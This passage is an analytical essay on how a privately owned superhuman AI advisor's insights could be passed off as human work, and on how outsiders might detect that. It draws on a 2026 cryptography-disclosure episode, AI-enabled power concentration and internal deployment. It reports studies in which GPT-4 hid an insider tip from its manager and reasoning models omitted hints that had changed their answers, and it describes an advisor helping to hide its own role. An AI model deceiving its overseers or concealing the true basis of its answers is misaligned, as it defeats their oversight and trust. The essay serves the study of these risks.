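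Dated records could settle some of the dispute. The pair's drafts could confirm what they had proved by 15 August, which OpenAI does not contest. OpenAI's prompts, which it says it offered to show them, could confirm that it gave its agents all four versions of the problem. The agents' logs could show whether and when anyone later steered them towards forced flows. But an outsider would have to trust that the logs were complete, and they would not include spoken remarks between employees.

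TNW lists other facts that would help, such as which OpenAI products the pair used and whether their data was eligible for training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on material from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default does not train on material from business accounts. If the pair's accounts were excluded, or if the model's training data ended before they wrote the relevant drafts, the model could not have learned from the drafts. Finding the drafts in the training data would not by itself show that they made any difference. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the drafts and repeat the whole effort, but a single failure might still be bad luck.

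In a less famous case, *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* relies on a date that the conference can confirm. The paper notes that it is based on an October conference submission, and that another group posted matching results while the authors were preparing the public version. The conference has its own copy of the submission, which is good evidence that they did not take the results from the other group's posted paper. One group could still have heard about the other's work before October. Both groups could also have got the same idea by asking the same AI model the same question, without knowing of each other.

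Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned after the Navier–Stokes announcement that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas, since even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort. A mathematician who wants to keep a proof private can still protect her claim to it by publishing the file's hash, or fingerprint. When she releases the proof, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that she had that exact text on the earlier date, but this doesn't show whether she or a machine came up with the proof.

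## Whether insights from a superhuman AI advisor could pass as human discovery

Someone who owned a private AI advisor better than any human expert might repeatedly present its ideas as human discoveries. How long the deception lasted would depend on whom the owner had to deceive and about what.

Suppose a small battery company secretly has such an advisor. The advisor names a new electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside a battery, and the company's chemists make it, test it and publish the results. Journal referees will spend a few hours on the paper and care mainly about whether the tests are sound. If the company patents the electrolyte, it may have to defend in court, at any time in the next 20 years, its claim that a chemist conceived it. Competitors will study the company for as long as it keeps beating them.

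The company is hiding both that a machine thought of this electrolyte and that the company owns a better machine than anyone else's. Admitting the machine's role would embarrass the company and might lose it the patent. But if outsiders learned how good the machine was, they would reconsider everything the company had ever achieved, and rivals would try to copy or steal the machine. An owner might well admit that a machine thought of the electrolyte to keep the machine's full ability secret.

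### What the owner would need

An insight is easiest to disguise if people could have reached it by a known method. If the electrolyte resembles compounds already on the market, the company can say that its chemists tested 200 similar ones and picked the best. For that to be true, the chemists would have to run the tests, which would use up much of the time the advisor had saved. If the compound works for reasons no chemist yet understands, the company has no known method to credit. It could publish smaller results that lead up to the compound over several years, but a competitor might use them to find the compound first.

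Whoever claims a discovery also has to answer questions about it, and an AI advisor is much more useful for this than a wiretap. Officers who got a car, an intersection and a time from the DEA's Special Operations Division could learn nothing more from the source, but a chemist with a new compound can ask her advisor to teach her the theory and predict the objections. After a few months she may understand the compound as well as if she had discovered it.

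An AI advisor's role is easier to conceal when fewer people know about it. If each person independently has a 2 percent chance per year of revealing the secret, the chance of a leak within five years is about 26 percent with three people and 64 percent with ten. With a hundred people, a leak is almost certain. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could do those people's work. Similarly, an advisor that can also plan experiments and analyse results would reduce the number of employees who need to know a research secret.

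The owner also needs a believable rate of success. Suppose a good laboratory of the company's size makes one major advance every five years on average. By chance, about one in four such laboratories will make at least two in five years, but only one in 1,700 will make at least six. If the world has 10,000 similar laboratories, about six of them will honestly make that many, so the record alone would not prove that the company was hiding anything. But if the company's six advances were in batteries, antibiotics and computer chips, luck would be a poor explanation, because chemists who are good at one of these seldom know much about the others. The company could hold some of the ideas back, but the square root law for hidden signals would limit how many it could use.

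Finally, the owner must avoid leaving revealing records. A battery company will have trouble explaining why it rents a huge amount of computing power or hires people who used to train language models. It will also have trouble explaining its stored prompts if they come out in a lawsuit. An AI company has the computing power and staff anyway, so it can hide an advisor much more easily than almost anyone else.

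Meeting all these requirements at once is hard. To announce discoveries in three fields, the company needs experts in each to defend them, and those experts will either know the secret or start to wonder where the ideas come from. One person could use the advisor to build one brilliant career with far less risk of exposure.

### Proofs, designs, forecasts and strategies

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "oracles," AI systems that only answer questions. He pointed out that people could get useful work even from an oracle they distrusted by asking it for proofs, which a simple mechanical procedure can check. A journal's readers can also check a proof this way without learning who found it.

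Tests can also show that a design such as the electrolyte works, but the search for a new electrolyte normally produces many failed samples. If the company made the right compound on its first try, a former employee or a patent opponent could notice that there were no failures. The company can produce real failed samples to fill this gap, but doing so would delay its work.

Forecasts are different because people judge them largely by the forecaster's record. Suppose that on a set of hard yes-or-no questions the best human forecasters are right 75 percent of the time and the advisor is right 90 percent of the time. By the method used earlier for police searches, the average evidence from each published forecast is

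D = 0.9 × ln (0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × ln (0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.07

It therefore takes about 95 forecasts to accumulate evidence of 1,000 to 1. Someone who publishes one every trading day will reach that level in less than five months, while a government that uses the advisor for five public predictions a year will take 19 years.

Unlike a mathematician, a forecaster who wants others to act on her predictions therefore needs a track record, because people have little reason to believe her without one. But a record good enough to persuade them may also reveal that an AI helped her. An investor can avoid this problem by acting on the forecasts herself. Outsiders then see her profits but not her predictions, and profits depend a good deal on luck.

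Strategic advice may be the hardest kind to detect. If a minister asks an AI advisor how to open a negotiation and gets a good treaty, observers can credit her skill, a weak opponent or luck. They have few similar negotiations to compare it with, and they can't replay it with a program as investigators replay a chess game. The minister can't replay it either, so she may not know how much the advice helped. Bostrom suggested that people could check a random sample of answers when answers are hard to check, but for a treaty even one check may be impossible.

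### Crediting a public model

Before language models became common, the owner of a secret AI advisor would have had to credit its insights to human talent. By late 2026, mathematicians were thanking named AI models in print, and by one estimate nearly nine in ten new biomedical papers had some help from AI. An owner could now admit to using AI and lie only about which one, to hide that theirs was better than other people's. Saying "We asked ChatGPT" would explain quick results, success in unfamiliar fields and a large computing bill.

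A sceptic can test this cover story by putting the same question to the public model, but failing to reproduce the insight would prove little. Suppose the owner says she got one good answer in 10,000 runs. Even if that were true, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about a 90 percent chance of getting none. The company that runs the model could check its logs for her session, but she could avoid that by crediting a model that anyone can download and run privately.

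Crediting a public model is believable only for insights that such a model might produce with luck or skilled guidance. A mathematician loses little by crediting a machine, but the battery company could lose its patent. The company might therefore have to tell the patent office that a chemist made the discovery while letting competitors believe that she had used a public model, and a competitor who sued would learn of both accounts.

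Now that AI use is common, people are also quicker to suspect it. In 2015, a rival who saw a remarkable run of discoveries might have put the chance that a secret superhuman AI was behind them at one in a million. Evidence 1,000 times more likely with such an AI than without one would have raised that to about one in 1,000. If the rival started at one in 100 today, the same evidence would raise the chance to 91 percent.

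### How long a lead could last

Bostrom thought that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could give its operator a lead large enough to dominate the world, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson and his colleagues worry about a few people having exclusive access to AI systems unmatched at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examines how this could begin. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a company could keep its best ones for itself. If those models sped up its research, the company could become far more powerful without outsiders noticing.

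The advisor could also help with the concealment. British officers had to judge for themselves how often they could act on Ultra without exposing it. A superhuman advisor could estimate what each rival knew, suggest the most believable second route to a discovery, and warn its owner when to stop using its insights.

The main counterargument is that a second route takes time, and rivals may have similar AIs. If the battery company spends six months on experiments it doesn't need, and a competitor's AI is three months behind, the competitor may publish first. A source quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Bostrom looked at past races, such as those for the atomic bomb and the first satellites, and in most of them the second country followed within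 months or a few years.

A lead in AI is not the same as a lead in batteries, because a competitor that catches up in AI still has to ask its machine about electrolytes. An AI's owner who works on problems nobody else cares about could be the only one with an insight for much longer than 90 days. But rivals can learn from a rumour what to ask, as the Navier–Stokes dispute showed.

People also like credit, and AI companies have a commercial reason to give it to their models. Investment funds and intelligence agencies lack this reason, since funds want money and agencies want information. The many discoveries that AI companies have announced are therefore poor evidence that nobody is hiding any, because these companies gain more from publicity than other owners of AI do.

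### The weakness in elliptic curves

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies tried to keep a discovery secret for national security reasons, but they never pretended that a person had made it. Outsiders worked out much of what it was within days from officials' advice.

Similar work had been public in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used an AI model to find attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, but the next discoveries did. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet." They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings,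 and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

Rumours of the discovery began before it was officially announced, and they were apparently wrong about what it was. In the last weekend of November, an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement that a panel of cryptographers had not yet published. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said he had heard an AI laboratory might have cracked RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining such a claim. Some of this was probably guesswork. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that the laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more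 bombshells."

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. In a separate statement, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies that deal with cybersecurity, said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use," but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Officials did not name the affected systems but gave operators a list of what to look for.

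Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, analysed that list the same day. The NSA told operators to check for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The curves to check for included P-256 and Curve25519, which protect much of the internet's traffic. The NSA did not tell operators to look for RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would need a large quantum computer and officials had mentioned no progress towards one.

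The distinction between large and small curves makes mathematical sense. In elliptic curve cryptography, the starting point G is public. A user picks a secret number k and publishes the point kG, which is G added to itself k times by a special rule. Recovering k from kG with the best published method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve and about 2¹⁹² on P-384. Suppose a new attack cut the exponent by a third. Breaking the 256-bit curve would then take about 2⁸⁵ steps, which a very rich organisation might just manage, but breaking P-384 would take 2¹²⁸, which is still far out of reach.

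Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure about the same list. The NSA had already specified P-384 and RSA with large keys in earlier guidance, so Hurst would have expected to see them in the advisory with or without a new attack. This is a good objection, because a list that would look the same either way has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however suggestive it seems during a week of rumours.

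The changes in the NSA's advice were better evidence. The agency now accepted a hybrid method that combines post-quantum encryption with Curve25519, which Valsorda said went against all its previous recommendations. This suggests that the agency was in a hurry. It also allowed some older systems to keep RSA with 2048-bit keys, which cryptographers normally consider somewhat weaker than P-256, and this suggests that RSA was not the reason for the hurry.

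Outsiders could also draw conclusions from which systems the warning left out. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin reasoned that if RSA was still acceptable, AI systems had probably made no progress on factoring. Warning about every system would have protected the secret better. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, did roughly that when he confirmed that "we were briefed on something" and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, according to posts quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Such broad advice reveals less about the discovery, but it leads people to replace systems that may be sound.

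Five days after the advisory, The New York Times reported that the weakness affected elliptic curves, but only a weaker version of them. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) says the newspaper's sources claimed that Anthropic had known about it since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated it in November. Valsorda seems to have been right. The word "replicate" also fits a little awkwardly with the companies' statement that they had found the weaknesses separately, since a team that knows a weakness exists has a much easier search than one that doesn't. Outsiders can't tell which word is more accurate without the dates that the companies are withholding.

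### A cover story the NSA did not use

The secret lasted about two months, although at least two AI companies and several government agencies knew about it, and officials had briefed others. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know the details are "sworn to secrecy" and would lose access to further information if they talked. They also wanted other people to stop using the weak curves, but could not ask for that without drawing attention to the curves. The British had a similar difficulty when they used decrypts to steer convoys away from U-boats. Someone who wanted to use the weakness to read other people's messages would not have needed to advise anybody.

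The NSA could have concealed more by citing only the good public reasons it had for urgency. Quantum computers may one day break both RSA and elliptic curves, and a deadline for buying quantum-resistant equipment was only 30 days away. With only those reasons given, readers like Hurst would have found little to surprise them in the NSA's list of algorithms.

Some people reached the wrong explanation without the agency's help. Two days before the advisory, Anthropic had published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the advisory as following from those papers. The companies said on 5 December that the papers had nothing to do with the hidden weaknesses. Nobody has shown that Anthropic timed its papers as a distraction, but they had that effect for three days.

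Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA used the quantum explanation in this way in 2015. That year, citing quantum computing, the agency dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms, restored RSA, and told suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves to wait for post-quantum methods. Wang objects that quantum computers threaten RSA as well, and thinks the agency already knew of a weakness in the smaller curves. If so, the NSA was using parallel construction, giving a true public reason in place of a secret one.

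The theory is possible, and the NSA has kept such a secret before, with DES, but the evidence for it is thin. The agency's older list already required P-384 for top secret information, so the agency would have dropped P-256 anyway when it moved to a single, higher standard. The NSA also explained at the time that older systems using RSA would stay in use longer than it had planned. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency knew.

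The companies might have been able to pass the attack off as human work, though they did not try. A university cryptographer could have published it under her own name, and anyone could have confirmed that it worked. Since mathematicians had studied these curves for 40 years without finding such an attack, her colleagues would certainly have asked which AI model she had used. She could have named a public one, which would have been believable in 2026, at least until people started asking what else the model could break.

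### AI systems that give a false basis for an answer

An owner who knows that an insight came from the advisor may still not know how the advisor reached it. The advisor's explanation can be wrong, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model, manage a simulated investment portfolio for a struggling company whose managers wanted better results. A colleague passed on a secret tip about a coming merger, although management had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable. GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. When it reported the trade to its manager, it left out the tip about nine times out of ten and cited ordinary market reasons. This was a cover story rather than full parallel construction, because the model had not reached the decision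 a second time from the market data.

GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers had designed the situation to put it under pressure. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen's team asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The explanations that left it out were longer on average, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

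The study does not show that the models left out the hints on purpose. Later work suggests that the problem is smaller when the hidden influence is complicated. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment with hints so difficult that a model had to work through them in writing to use them. The written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that people or programs that read a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour much more reliably than those that saw only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning generally made this easier. A model can therefore leave out a simple hint more easily than a long derivation, just as a police officer can leave a number plate out of a report more easily than a year of surveillance.

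This creates a risk for the battery company even if the company is honest. Suppose the advisor's training data included a competitor's confidential drafts, and the electrolyte came from them. The advisor could give a sound chemical argument for the electrolyte without mentioning the drafts. The chemists would believe the argument, defend it sincerely, and deny copying anyone.

### What companies must report about internal models

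Outsiders would find a secret advisor more easily if its owner had to report it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to requiring this. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

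The public cannot see these summaries, and they cover only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A company whose internal model had designed a better battery or beaten the stock market would have no reason to mention it. These rules would not cover a fund that had stolen a model or built one with less computing power.

The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. According to its preamble, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only advises its owner's research staff might well be exempt. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government when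 they were training very large models, whether or not they planned to release them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these rules makes a company report what its model has discovered. The NSA was considering such a rule for cryptography in December 2026. Geo News reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered research in the field at the agency's request. It also reported that the agency had proposed that people who do sensitive work hold security clearances and that it get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements. The NSA told The New York Times that it was working with the laboratories to defend against the threat and was not slowing technology down.

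Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He is probably right in the long run, but even a few months' lead could be valuable to an agency whose job includes reading other countries' messages. If the NSA saw a new attack first, it could warn the public or use the attack itself. If it then passed tips to the police, they would need another way to explain how they got the evidence.
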